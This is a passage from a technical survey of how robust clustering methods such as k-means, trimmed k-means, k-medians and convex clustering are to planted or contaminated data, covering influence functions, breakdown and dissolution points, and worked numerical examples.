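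Under those conditions, the k-means boundary already minimises the error rate E, so moving it slightly does not change E to first order. The first-order effect comes only from how the planted points themselves are scored. If they carry the label of the left-hand group and lie on the left, they count as correct, the error rate falls to (1 − ε)E, and its influence function is −E. If they carry that label but lie on the right, they count as errors, the rate rises to (1 − ε)E + ε, and the influence function is 1 − E. Neither value depends on how far away x is.

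Ruwet and Haesbroeck checked this on samples of 500 points from two groups centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 1. The best possible error rate is 15.87%. All the planted points belonged to the left-hand group. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulations of 2-means.

| Planted points | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 16.12% |
| 1% at −4 | 15.80% | 16.16% |
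| 1% at 4 | 16.86% | 16.17% |
| 5% at −4 | 15.95% | 17.39% |
| 1% at −40 | 49.00% | 50.00% |

With 1% of points at −4, the influence function predicts that the training error will fall by 0.16 percentage points, and it fell by 0.15. The test error rose by only 0.04 points. With five times as much contamination, the test error rose by 1.27 points. This is roughly thirty times as much, close to the factor of 25 expected if the effect is proportional to ε². In the last row, the centres jump again, so that one is at the planted points and the other covers both groups. The first-order prediction for that row is the same small fall in training error as at −4.

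When the groups are unequal, contamination can also lower the test error. K-means tends to put its boundary too close to the centre of the larger group. With 30% of the data in the left-hand group, planting 5% contamination at −4 happened to correct this bias by pulling the boundary back towards the smaller group. The test error fell from 18.69% to 14.11%, close to the best possible 13.87%. Planting points on the side of the larger group made the bias worse.

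A better score on contaminated data is therefore poor evidence that the contamination has left the clusters unchanged. Anyone who knows which points are planted should exclude them from the score, and even then an improvement may be due to chance.

### Related measures

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, Lai and Bayraktar (2018) define an adversarial influence function for an attacker who sees the whole dataset and may alter every point, subject to a limit η on the average size of the changes. It is the largest shift in the estimate that the attacker can cause, divided by η, as η goes to zero. This is the derivative version of the small shifts described earlier. If the limit applies to the average absolute change, the attacker can move the mean by at most η, so its adversarial influence is 1. For an odd number n of points, the attacker can move the median by nη by changing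 only the middle point, so its adversarial influence is n. The mean is therefore safer than the median against tiny changes to every value, although the median is safer against a few gross errors. Lai and Bayraktar prove that this conflict between the two kinds of robustness is general for the estimates they study, and they derive compromises.

In work on coresets, which are small weighted samples that preserve the cost of every possible clustering, sensitivity has a specific meaning. Lucic, Bachem and Krause (2016), in *Linear-Time Outlier Detection via Sensitivity*, define a point's sensitivity as its cost divided by the average cost per point, using the set of k centres that makes this ratio largest. For one-dimensional data and k = 1, the sensitivity is 1 + (x − m)²/V, where m is the mean of the data and V is the variance. Sensitivity therefore depends on all possible centres, unlike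 the influence function, which concerns only the fitted ones. If the data consists of k equally large groups of coinciding points, each point lies exactly on its fitted centre and has no influence on it. Lucic and colleagues show that the point's sensitivity is nevertheless at least k, because some other choice of centres gives its group a high cost. Confusingly, they call an upper bound on sensitivity "influence" and use it to score outliers.

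*Average sensitivity* measures how much a clustering changes when data are lost at random. It is the average number of memberships that differ after one deletes a random point, clusters the rest, and matches the new clusters to the old ones as well as possible. In the running example, deleting one point of a large sample changes only that point's membership, so the average is 1. In *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that splits the data into ever smaller clusters and prove that, for a fixed accuracy setting, its average sensitivity grows no faster than k ln n. They also construct datasets on which single linkage does badly, although they find it stable on data with strong cluster structure. They intend the measure for settings where random noise is common and attacks are rare. It is a poor guide to the effects of poisoning,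 since Biggio and colleagues' bridges joined or shattered clusters that random additions barely changed.

Machine learning researchers also use influence functions to trace a neural network's output to its training examples, by estimating how the output would change if one example counted slightly more or less. The mathematics is much the same, with the network's parameters in place of the centres and the second derivatives of the training loss in place of M. When the network is an encoder, the calculation estimates how training examples affect the embeddings. The influence function of a cluster centre takes the embeddings as given, so it does not measure harm from poisoning the encoder.

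## Breakdown points for clusterings

The breakdown point is the smallest share of contamination that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. Unlike the influence function, it accounts for jumps to a different solution. Hampel introduced it for distributions in 1968, and Donoho and Huber gave the version for finite datasets in 1983.

Let T(X) be the estimate computed from a dataset X of n points. The addition breakdown point is the smallest fraction m/(n + m) for which adding m points can push the estimate arbitrarily far from T(X). The replacement breakdown point is the smallest fraction m/n for which replacing m points can do the same. For an estimate of spread, collapse to zero also counts as breakdown.

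In the earlier example of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, replacing one number can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's replacement breakdown point is 1/5, and in general 1/n. Replacing two numbers leaves the median between 1 and 5, because three genuine numbers remain and the middle value can't fall outside their range. Replacing three can move the median arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 3/5. As n grows, the breakdown point tends to 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. *Robustness and Outliers*, by García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, gives the same limits. No sensible estimate of a single centre can have a limit above 1/2, because once half the data is planted, it can be an exact copy of the genuine half moved far away, and the data can't be used to tell which half is genuine.

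### One distant point and k-means

The k-means method has the same breakdown point as the mean. Suppose we add one point x far from the n genuine points. If the clusters stay as they were, x joins one of them, and the objective grows roughly with the square of the distance. If x instead gets its own centre and the remaining k − 1 centres cover the genuine data, the objective does not depend on x. Beyond some distance, this second solution must have the lower objective, and a centre then moves with x, however far away x is. The addition breakdown point is therefore 1/(n + 1), the smallest possible value. The same argument applies to every penalty that grows without bound with distance, including the unsquared distance, but not to a loss that levels off.

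To find where the switch happens, one needs the cost of joining two groups. By the identity that justified the second step of Lloyd's algorithm, joining groups of sizes a and b whose means lie a distance L apart raises the sum of squares by

ab/(a + b) · L².

In the running example, each interval holds 49.5% of the data and the planted point mass 1%. Keeping the intervals apart means joining the planted mass to the right-hand one, at an average cost per point of

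0.99/12 + (0.495 × 0.01/0.505)(x − 1.5)² = 0.0825 + 0.0098(x − 1.5)².

Merging the intervals and giving the planted mass its own centre costs 0.99 × 2.333 = 2.31, wherever x is.

| Position x of the planted 1% | Cost of keeping the intervals apart | Cost of merging them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.31 |
| 16 | 2.14 | 2.31 |
| 17 | 2.44 | 2.31 |
| 20 | 3.44 | 2.31 |

The two costs are equal at x ≈ 16.6. The same comparison works for any two groups of equal size. Let Δ be the distance between their means, and let D be the distance from the planted group to the nearer of them. Each genuine group has a share (1 − ε)/2 of the data. Merging the two adds (1 − ε)Δ²/4 to the average cost, and joining the planted group to its neighbour adds (1 − ε)ε/(1 + ε) · D². The spread within each group is the same in both solutions and cancels. Merging is therefore cheaper when

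ε/(1 + ε) > Δ²/(4D²).

For a single point added to n others, ε is 1/(n + 1), and the condition becomes D > (Δ/2)√(n + 2). With Δ = 3, one point among 10,000 has to be more than 150 away from the nearer centre, and one among a million has to be more than 1,500 away. A breakdown point of 1/(n + 1) therefore means that one added point can ruin the clustering, but only if the space is large enough for it to lie that far away.

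Adding a single point can also break down several methods that people regard as robust. García-Escudero and colleagues report that Hennig showed this in 2004 for mixtures of t-distributions, whose heavy tails are meant to absorb outliers, and for Gaussian mixtures with an extra uniform component spread over the range of the data to catch noise. Both methods withstand moderate outliers and fail only when a point is extremely far out, but the breakdown point does not reflect this resistance.

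### Why the data matter

The breakdown point of a clustering method depends on the dataset, whereas the median's is the same for every dataset of a given size. If the data form one round group and the user asks for two clusters, the second centre has no natural place, and one distant point will attract it. It is not clear that this result is wrong. García-Escudero and colleagues conclude that no reasonable clustering method can have a good breakdown point on all datasets.

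Gallegos and Ritter (2005) distinguish three breakdown points in *A Robust Method for Cluster Analysis*. The individual breakdown point is defined for a single dataset. The universal breakdown point is the lowest individual value over all datasets, and the restricted breakdown point is the lowest over a chosen class of datasets, such as those with clear clusters. Gallegos and Ritter computed these breakdown points for a method that discards a share α of the points and fits k normally distributed clusters with a common covariance matrix to the rest.

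The universal breakdown point of the centres is only 2/n, however many points the method may discard. For example, suppose trimmed k-means with k = 2 may discard two of ten points, eight of which lie between 0 and 1 and the others at 100 and 200. It discards the points at 100 and 200. If two of the eight points are then moved to about a million, almost on top of each other, discarding them would leave 100 and 200 in the fit, and the smallest possible sum of squared distances to the centres would be about 5,000. Discarding 100 and 200 instead, and giving the distant pair its own cluster, brings the sum below 2. The method therefore still discards 100 and 200, which the definition counts as genuine points, and one centre moves to about a million.

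The covariance matrix is much more robust. Under mild conditions on n, it withstands up to αn + k − 1 replacements on every dataset, more than the number of points discarded. This is possible because isolated replacements can each form a one-point cluster, which adds nothing to the estimated spread wherever its centre lies.

The centres are also robust on datasets with clear clusters. Gallegos and Ritter require every natural cluster to hold more than 2αn points and the clusters to be far apart relative to their spread. Under these conditions, the restricted breakdown point is exactly α + 1/n. No method that discards αn points can do better, because if αn + 1 points are replaced, at least one replacement must stay in the fit.

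Their own example suggests that the separation condition is very cautious. Five points lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and five more, with the same spacing, begin after a gap of width a. The method looks for two clusters and may discard two points. The theorem guarantees that the centres survive any two replacements if a is greater than 20. Gallegos and Ritter worked through what they call a decisive pair of replacements, in which the second and third points of the right-hand group move far away together. There are two competing solutions:

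- Keep the distant pair as a cluster, put the first point of the right-hand group with the left-hand group, and discard the last two. The sum of squares is 10 + (5/6)(a + 2)², plus a negligible amount for the pair.
- Discard the distant pair and keep the three points that remain on the right as a cluster. The sum of squares is 56/3.

The second solution is better once the gap *a* exceeds about 1.23, which is slightly more than the spacing within the groups. At that gap, the breakdown point rises from 2/10 to 3/10. Ordinary k-means has a breakdown point of 1/10 for every *a*.

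The 2005 condition had a more serious weakness, because large datasets do not satisfy it and the theorem therefore gave no guarantee as n grows. The same two researchers removed this restriction in *Trimming algorithms for clustering contaminated grouped data and their robustness* (Gallegos and Ritter, 2009) and allowed the clusters to differ in shape within limits. For k well-separated clusters of nearly equal size, their restricted breakdown point can be arbitrarily close to 1/(2k). The exact version of the result also requires (1 − 2α)n to be greater than k(k − 1)d, in part because estimating a covariance matrix in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 points. For 100 clusters of 3,072-dimensional embeddings, the dataset must have more than 30 million points.

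Ruwet and others obtained a similar result for TCLUST in 2013. According to García-Escudero and colleagues, its restricted breakdown point also approaches the trimming level α on well-separated data, under a slightly weaker separation condition than the one in the 2009 paper. Without trimming, the restricted breakdown point of these methods is 0 even on well-separated data, because they have to fit every point.

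### The smallest cluster sets a limit

Trimming cannot raise the breakdown point above the share of the smallest cluster. Suppose a cluster has 100 members among 10,000 points, and an adversary adds 100 points in a tighter group far away. With k fixed, the method has to give up one group, and the planted group scores at least as well as the genuine one on any criterion that rewards compactness and size. An adversary who can replace points needs only half as many, because moving 50 members of the cluster to a distant spot leaves 50 genuine points and 50 planted ones.

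For k clusters of equal size, the two limits are 1/k and 1/(2k). Gallegos and Ritter's 2009 result therefore comes arbitrarily close to the best possible value for replacement. That value falls from 25% for two clusters to 0.5% for a hundred. For an average cluster at the lowest level of the DINOv3 curation, the limit is about 85 well-placed images out of 17 billion.

The limit also constrains the user's choice of α. A method that discards 2% of the data can discard an entire genuine cluster that contains 1% of the data. García-Escudero and colleagues advise against setting α above the size of the smallest cluster of interest, so the user again has to choose a minimum cluster size, as Hennig recommends.

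### Small planted sets at bounded distance

All of these results let the planted points lie arbitrarily far away. In *Clustering Oligarchies*, Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) studied how much a small set of planted points can change a clustering when no two points are more than 1 apart. They measured the change as the share of pairs of genuine points that go from the same cluster to different clusters, or the reverse.

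Suppose that the genuine data consists of k clusters, each of diameter at most s, and that points in different clusters are always more than R times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Let b be the share of the data in the largest cluster. Ackerman and colleagues proved that adding m points to the n genuine ones changes at most a share

(8/R²)(1 + 4m/(ns²)) + 2kb²

of the pairs under k-means. For 100 equal clusters with R = 10, s = 0.1 and 0.1% added points, the bound is 0.13.

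Other methods can fail badly on the same small set. When single, average and complete linkage must return exactly k clusters, they always find a sufficiently well-separated clustering if one exists. An adversary can exploit this by placing k − 1 points far from the genuine data and from each other, still within the allowed distance. The best-separated clustering then puts each of these points in its own cluster and all the genuine data in the remaining one. Lloyd's algorithm fails in the same way if it starts from centres chosen to be far apart. With random starting points, it behaves much like the k-means objective. Complete and average linkage held up well against the noise that Villani and colleagues had designed for HDBSCAN*, but they are vulnerable to these distant points.

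Ackerman and colleagues do not always treat such sensitivity as a fault. A town that wants no household to be too far from a fire station should let a few remote houses influence where the stations go.

The guarantee for k-means is weak. For k = 2, the larger cluster holds at least half the data, so 2kb² is at least 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. For many equal clusters, the term is 2/k, which is small, but so is the share of pairs that belong together. With 100 equal clusters, 2/k is 2%, yet two completely unrelated partitions of this kind disagree on just under 2% of pairs. Merging two of the hundred clusters changes only 0.02% of pairs. The theorem rules out a collapse in which most of the data ends up in one cluster, but it cannot show that any particular cluster survives.

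### The dissolution point

Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, measures robustness one cluster at a time. To compare a cluster C with a group D, he uses the Jaccard similarity

|C ∩ D| / |C ∪ D|,

the number of points in both divided by the number in at least one. After adding points and clustering again, one removes the added points from every new cluster and looks for the group most similar to C. If even the best similarity is at most 1/2, the cluster has dissolved. The dissolution point of C is the smallest share of added points that can make this happen.

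If two clusters of 100 points merge, each has a best similarity of 100/200 = 0.5, so both dissolve. If a cluster of 100 merges with a cluster of 60, the larger has a similarity of 100/160, or about 0.63, and survives, while the smaller has a similarity of 60/160, or about 0.38, and dissolves. A cluster of 100 that splits into parts of 60 and 40 survives because its similarity to the larger part is 0.6. In the running example with 1% of the data at x = 20, both intervals dissolve.

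The threshold of 1/2 is the lowest that allows every cluster to dissolve. When a cluster containing all the data splits in two, the larger part has a similarity of at least 1/2 to the original, so a split into two could not dissolve it under a lower threshold.

Because the comparison ignores added points, it fails to detect some kinds of harm. If 300 planted conversations join a cluster of 100 genuine ones and no genuine conversation moves, the similarity is 1, even though someone using the cluster's size to measure a topic's popularity would get four times the true number.

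With a fixed k, k-means and k-medoids do as badly under the dissolution point as under the breakdown point, and trimmed k-means again does better on well-clustered data. But the dissolution point also applies to methods that estimate no centres. García-Escudero and colleagues report that single and complete linkage are robust in this sense if the user cuts the tree of merges at a fixed height, because a distant outlier then stays separate. If the user asks for a fixed number of clusters, the outlier takes up one of them.

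### Bridging a wide gap

Hennig's second criterion, isolation robustness, requires that for any given number of added points, a method keeps two clusters separate if the gap between them is wide enough. Single linkage with a fixed cutoff meets this criterion because a wider gap takes more points to bridge. The attacks by Biggio and colleagues succeeded because the gaps in their data were narrow enough for a few points to bridge, and isolation robustness offers no protection when gaps are that narrow.

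No method with a fixed k is isolation robust, because k may be wrong for the data. Suppose three tight groups of 100 points lie on a line at 0, 100 and 200.1, and k = 2. K-means has to merge two neighbouring groups. Merging the left and middle groups gives a within-cluster sum of squares of 50 × 100² = 500,000, and merging the middle and right groups gives 50 × 100.1², or about 501,000, so k-means merges the left and middle groups. Adding a single point at 0 raises the first sum to about 502,500, and k-means now merges the middle and right groups. Both original clusters have dissolved, with a best similarity of 0.5 each, even though the added point was not an outlier. Scaling all the distances by the same factor does not change this result, so it can happen however wide the gaps between the groups are.

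García-Escudero and colleagues describe the same problem for trimmed k-means with four groups and k = 3, where the bounded influence function again does not indicate that the switch can occur.

Choosing k from the data avoids some of these failures. If breakdown means losing a cluster but not adding one, choosing k by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against the number of parameters, makes even ordinary Gaussian mixtures robust to arbitrarily extreme outliers. An extreme outlier gets its own component, and only points placed in the gaps between clusters can destroy an existing one. However, choosing k by the average silhouette width, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, is not isolation robust.

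### Embeddings of length 1

The classical breakdown point is not useful for embeddings of length 1, because no share of contamination can send a centre to infinity. Even the mean never breaks down by this definition. Clusters can still merge, and the cost comparison above shows when.

Suppose two tight clusters of equal size have embeddings with a cosine of 0.8 between them, so the squared distance between the clusters is Δ² = 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Suppose also that a tight planted group is orthogonal to both, so D² = 2. Then Δ²/(4D²) = 0.05, and 2-means merges the real clusters when ε/(1 + ε) exceeds 0.05, which means ε above about 5.3%. The next table gives the threshold for other cosines and for a planted group as far as possible from both clusters on the sphere.

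| Cosine between the clusters | Planted group orthogonal to both | Planted group on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment with an encoder, and an attacker who controls only the inputs may be unable to place embeddings on the far side of the sphere. Real clusters are also more diffuse. If the average cosine between members of the same cluster is 0.49, the cluster centres have length 0.7. With the same angle between the centres and the same orthogonal planted group, the threshold falls from 5.3% to 3.4% because the centres are closer together. When clusters are diffuse, another partition may also achieve a lower clustering objective than the true one before the two clusters merge.

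With more clusters, the share the attacker needs is much smaller. If all clusters have the same size, the planted group has to outnumber a fraction

Δ²/(2D² − Δ²)

of one cluster, whatever k is. For the cosines in the illustration this is one ninth. Take 10,000 embeddings in 100 tight clusters of 100, with one pair at a cosine of 0.8 and the others further apart. Merging that pair adds 50 × 0.4 = 20 to the sum of squares. Eleven planted vectors orthogonal to all the clusters would add 19.8 by joining one of them, and twelve would add 21.4. Twelve vectors, or 0.12% of the data, are therefore enough to dissolve two clusters of 100. The smallest-cluster limit would allow a better method to withstand several times as many.

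### Asking for a stated amount of damage

The threshold in this illustration is the share of contamination that causes one specific kind of harm. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) generalizes this idea to estimates that are single numbers. For a chosen distance η, the threshold breakdown point is the smallest share m/n of points whose replacement can move the estimate by at least η. As η goes to infinity, this becomes the classical breakdown point. The paper also defines the reverse quantity, the m-sensitivity, which is the largest shift that replacing m points can cause.

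The median of the numbers 1 to 99 is 50. An adversary must replace ten numbers to move it to 60, for example by swapping the ten smallest for very large ones. The threshold breakdown point for η = 10 is therefore 10/99, or about 10%, while the classical value is 50/99. The first figure is much more informative for an analyst who would already consider an error of 10 serious. For the mean, one replacement is enough for every η.

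Ke and Avella Medina derive an exact formula for estimates that minimise a sum of convex losses. If ψ is the derivative of the loss, m replacements can raise the estimate θ by η when

m·ψ(∞) + Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ − η) ≥ 0,

where the sum leaves out the m smallest values. The m planted points pull upwards as hard as the loss allows, and the condition holds when they can at least balance the net pull of the remaining points at the new position. A similar condition covers downward shifts. The result depends on the actual data, so the analyst can compute it for the sample at hand, and a resampling procedure gives confidence intervals.

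Ke and Avella Medina apply the measure to estimates of location and spread and to hypothesis tests, not to clustering. Their formula would not apply directly to k-means, because a clustering has several centres and the k-means objective is not convex in them. Hennig's dissolution point already follows the same principle, but uses a fixed amount of damage to one cluster instead of η.

The two equal clusters at a cosine of 0.8 illustrate how such a measure could work for centres. Here the damage is the largest distance from an original centre to the nearest new one, and the planted group is orthogonal to both clusters. A planted share of about 3.7% causes damage of 0.1, and the damage grows to 0.14 as the share rises to 5.3%. The clusters then merge and the damage jumps to 0.32, so an attacker needs the same share to cause damage of 0.2 as to cause 0.3.

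## M-estimators for cluster centres

K-means gives way to distant points because it squares distances, so the obvious remedy is a gentler penalty. Huber proposed this for single centres in 1964. An M-estimator of a centre θ minimises

Σᵢ ρ(‖xᵢ − θ‖)

for some loss ρ, whose derivative ψ gives the strength with which a point at distance r pulls on the centre. This works well for one centre. With several centres, most of the protection disappears unless ρ itself has an upper limit.

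### Losses, pulls and weights

| Loss | ρ(r) | ψ(r) | Weight ψ(r)/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | r²/2 | r | 1 |
| Absolute | r | 1 | 1/r |
| Huber | r²/2 up to τ, then τr − τ²/2 | r up to τ, then τ | 1 up to τ, then τ/r |
| Tukey | (c²/6)[1 − (1 − r²/c²)³] up to c, then c²/6 | r(1 − r²/c²)² up to c, then 0 | (1 − r²/c²)² up to c, then 0 |
| Geman–McClure | μr²/(2(μ + r²)) | rμ²/(μ + r²)² | μ²/(μ + r²)² |

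The last two losses are called redescending because the pull rises and then falls back to or towards zero. Their ρ levels off, while the ρ of the other three grows without limit.

At the minimum the pulls cancel, which means that θ is a weighted mean of the data:

θ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = ψ(rᵢ)/rᵢ and rᵢ = ‖xᵢ − θ‖.

Because the weights depend on θ, the usual algorithm computes them at the current θ, moves θ to the weighted mean, and repeats. None of the weights in the table increases with distance, which ensures that no step raises the objective.

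The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000 is about 169. With Huber's loss and τ = 3, starting from the median 3.5, the number 1,000 gets a weight of 0.003 and the estimate settles at 3.6. From the same start, Tukey's loss with c = 6 gives 1,000 no weight and returns 3. But if the search starts at 1,000, it stays there, because the other five numbers then have zero weight. Redescending losses such as Tukey's are not convex, so the result can depend on the start even for a single centre.

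Clustering with any of these losses changes only the second step of Lloyd's algorithm. Each point still joins its nearest centre, because that centre gives the smallest loss. Each centre then moves to the M-estimate of its group instead of the mean.

With the absolute loss, the method is k-medians, which has two versions in more than one dimension. One takes the median of each coordinate separately, and the other minimises the sum of Euclidean distances. The coordinate version depends on the choice of axes, which have no special meaning for most embeddings. For the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate version returns the origin, while the Euclidean version returns their mean. Both resist distant points well when there is only one group, although their error under contamination can grow with the dimension d.

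### Why a bounded pull is not enough

The median has a breakdown point of 0.5, and *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) extends a breakdown point of at least 0.5 to medians of objects such as rankings. *An empirical comparison between stochastic and deterministic centroid initialisation for K-Means variations* (2019) infers from the median's breakdown point that k-medians is robust to outliers. This does not follow, because the 1999 result of García-Escudero and Gordaliza applies to generalised k-means, which replaces the square with another penalty, even when ψ is bounded.

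In the running example, 1% of planted data hardly moves the centres of k-medians until the intervals merge. The average costs of two solutions determine where that happens:

- If the intervals keep their own centres, the planted points join the right-hand one, and the cost is about 0.232 + 0.01x.
- If the planted points get their own centre, a single centre at 0 serves both intervals, at a cost of 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485.

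The costs are equal at x ≈ 125. The table gives this position for other losses.

| Loss | Position at which 1% of planted data merges the intervals |
|---|---|
| Squared | 16.6 |
| Huber, τ = 1 | 97 |
| Absolute | 125 |
| Squared, constant beyond distance 2 | Never |

Merging the intervals increases the clustering loss by a fixed amount, so any loss that grows without limit as a planted point moves away eventually exceeds it. A loss that grows more slowly still helps when the distance of planted points is limited. As the planted share ε shrinks, the distance needed to merge the intervals grows like 1/ε for k-medians but only like 1/√ε for k-means. One planted point among 10,000 would have to be about 12,500 away for k-medians, compared with 150 for k-means. García-Escudero and colleagues call the improvement "rather modest" and compare it to regression, where minimising absolute errors also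 fails if one observation lies at an extreme position.

### Capping the loss

Georgogiannis (2016), in *Robust k-means*, gives a formulation that makes the role of the cap clear. Each point may have an error term oᵢ, at a price f, and the method minimises

Σᵢ minⱼ minₒ [ ½‖xᵢ − cⱼ − o‖² + f(‖o‖) ].

If the penalty is λ times the length of o, minimising over o gives exactly Huber's loss with τ = λ. If the penalty is instead a constant λ²/2 for any non-zero o, the loss becomes ½ min(r², λ²), which stops growing at distance λ. In the running example with a 1% share of planted points, moving those points further out then does not increase their effect, and the intervals keep their centres for any λ between 2 and about 14.9.

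Georgogiannis proves that one replaced point can always break the method if f is convex, as in the case of Huber's loss. For functions like the fixed penalty, Georgogiannis states that the centres survive any single replacement but two replacements can break them on some datasets. The universal breakdown point is therefore 2/n, the same as for trimmed k-means.

One replacement differs from two because a centre used only by a distant planted point can be moved to a rejected genuine point z without raising the total. The move removes the penalty for rejecting z and adds one for rejecting the planted point, so the planted point has no advantage over z. A centre shared by two planted points close together avoids two penalties, which no single genuine point can match. In the earlier example of eight points between 0 and 1 and two more at 100 and 200, with k = 2 and λ = 5, if two of the eight move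 together to a million, a centre moves there too.

The exchange requires a rejected genuine point, and with a large λ there may be none. Suppose nine points lie between 0 and 1, a tenth lies at a million, and again k = 2 and λ = 5. Rejecting the tenth point adds 12.5 to the objective, whereas covering the other nine with one centre adds at most about 1.1. The best solution therefore gives the distant point its own centre, so a single outlier is enough to pull a centre away. The stated protection against one outlier depends on λ being small enough for the method to reject something. In the experiments, Georgogiannis chose λ so that the method rejected exactly as many points as the simulation had planted, which a user could not do without knowing that number.

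The method does much better on well-structured data. Georgogiannis adapts a theorem by Ben-David and Haghtalab to prove that, when the genuine points lie in k balls of radius R, outliers don't change how these points are grouped if the balls are far enough apart and λ lies in a certain range. For balls with equal numbers of points and the flat penalty, the centres must be more than 6.83R apart. The running example narrowly fails this condition, since its intervals have radius 0.5 and centres 3 apart. If the centres were 4 apart, with 1% contamination, any λ from 2 to about 5 would work. The range is empty once there are as many outliers as points in the smallest ball, which is consistent with the limit that the smallest cluster sets for every method.

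One simulation went slightly beyond the theorem, with two balls of 150 points in ten dimensions and 150 outliers spread uniformly over a larger box. Robust k-means and trimmed k-means both performed well, with almost the same results. However, scattered outliers are a mild test because no centre can be close to many of them at once.

For embeddings of length 1, the benefit of a different loss depends on how tight the clusters are. The example again has 10,000 embeddings in 100 clusters of 100, with one pair of clusters at a cosine of 0.8 and a tight planted group orthogonal to all of them. The table gives the number of planted vectors at which merging the pair starts to give a lower total loss. In the diffuse case, cluster centres have length 0.7, and every member is about 0.71 from its centre.

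| Loss | Tight clusters | Diffuse clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 12 | 8 |
| Distance | 45 | 6 |
| Squared distance, capped at 0.8 | 26 | 13 |

These figures come from comparing objective values, not from an experiment. K-medians has a clear advantage for tight clusters but none for diffuse ones, because merging two diffuse clusters increases a typical member's distance only from 0.71 to 0.75. Lowering the cap to 0.16 would protect tight clusters even better, since the attacker would need more than the smallest-cluster limit of 100 vectors. But it would also reject nearly every member of a diffuse cluster, since their squared distances are about 0.51.

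Choosing a cap therefore requires some knowledge of the clusters' spread. *Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization* (Maurer, Paudice and colleagues, 2021) avoids a fixed distance cap by ranking the losses and giving the largest ones no weight. Its guarantee assumes that the contamination does not concentrate around any candidate set of centres, an assumption that a tight group of planted points violates.

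### Convex clustering with Huber's loss

Convex clustering removes the competition for a fixed number of centres. It gives every point xᵢ its own fitted point uᵢ and adds a fusion penalty that draws the fitted points together. Liu, Sun and Tan (2019), in *Robust convex clustering*, replace the usual squared loss by Huber's loss ℓ, applied to each coordinate, and minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ − uᵢ) + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖.

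Two points belong to the same cluster if their fitted points coincide, and a larger λ produces fewer clusters. The objective is convex, so the outcome does not depend on a starting guess.

Without the fusion penalty, each uᵢ would simply equal xᵢ, and one distant point would make the fit arbitrarily bad. The breakdown point would be 1/n. With the penalty and all weights equal to 1, Liu and colleagues prove that it is at least 1/2, provided that

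τ√d < λ(n − ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋).

Huber's loss pulls a fitted point towards its data point with a strength of at most τ√d, while every other fitted point pulls on it with strength λ. If up to half the data moves far away, the fitted points of the genuine data pull each distant fitted point back with a combined strength of at least about λn/2. The result holds because the condition makes this combined pull stronger than the pull from Huber's loss.

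The same condition prevents the method from finding more than one cluster. If it returned two, the smaller would have at most n/2 members, and the fitted points outside it would pull each member with a combined strength of at least λn/2, which is more than the data could oppose. If it returned more than two, the other fitted points would pull the two furthest apart towards each other with a total strength of at least λn, while the data could oppose this with at most 2τ√d, which is less. So whenever the condition holds with equal weights, all n fitted points coincide and the method returns a single cluster. A breakdown point of 1/2 is then no more than one would expect from a single robust centre.

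Even without this difficulty, resistance to breakdown would not guarantee that the partition is preserved. It requires only that the fitted centres stay within a bounded distance of the original fit, and two clusters can merge, or one can split, while the centres stay within that bound.

The simulations by Liu and colleagues are more encouraging, but they use a different setting. The weights fall with distance, and the weight formula caps each coordinate's contribution so that a few corrupted coordinates don't cut a point's links to its own group. The researchers chose λ to produce the true number of clusters, two. Each dataset had 50 points in 20 or 50 dimensions. In 6% or 10% of the points, they replaced a fifth of the coordinates with random values between 10 and 20. The robust method averaged an adjusted Rand index of 1 in every case. Ordinary convex clustering with standard weights scored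 0 because it isolated one outlier and grouped everything else together. With the capped weights it scored between 0.06 and 0.37, so the Huber loss contributed most of the improvement.

*Robust continuous clustering* (Shah and Koltun, 2017) keeps the squared loss between xᵢ and uᵢ and instead applies the robust Geman–McClure loss to the distance between fitted points that are neighbours in a graph. Each link in the graph has an auxiliary weight, and for fixed weights the problem reduces to linear least squares. The best weight for a link of length y is μ²/(μ + y²)², the same as in the table of losses, so the algorithm is again a form of reweighting. Long links get little weight, so a mistaken link between two clusters can lose its influence. The method is therefore mainly a defence against bad links in the graph. A later method, *Deep Continuous Clustering*, trains the network that produces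 the embeddings as part of the same optimisation.

### Medians of blocks

A median of means estimates an average by dividing the n points into B blocks of equal size, taking the mean of each block, and returning the median of the B means. One distant point can move its block's mean arbitrarily far, but the median stays bounded as long as fewer than half the blocks contain such a point. With 10,000 points in 250 blocks of 40, the estimate withstands any 124 planted points, but 125 may be enough to break it if each falls in a different block. Larger blocks make the estimate more efficient on clean data but less tolerant of contamination.

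For clustering, Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard (2020), in *K-bMOM*, combine this idea with Lloyd's algorithm. In each round the algorithm

1. draws B random blocks, with replacement;
2. assigns the points in each block to the nearest current centres and computes the block's own means and its k-means cost;
3. ranks the blocks by cost and adopts the centres of the block in the middle.

A block of b points is free of contamination with probability (1 − ε)^b. When this probability exceeds 1/2 and B is large, it is almost certain that most blocks are clean. For ε = 1%, blocks can therefore have up to 68 points. Drawing the blocks with replacement raises the tolerated share of contaminated points for a single mean from 1/(2b) to about 0.69/b.

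Clustering needs large blocks because a block with no points from a cluster cannot be used to estimate that cluster's centre. With 100 equal clusters, it takes about 519 random draws on average to get a point from every cluster. Blocks of that size tolerate only about 0.13% contamination, compared with a smallest-cluster limit of close to 1% for added points in the same data.

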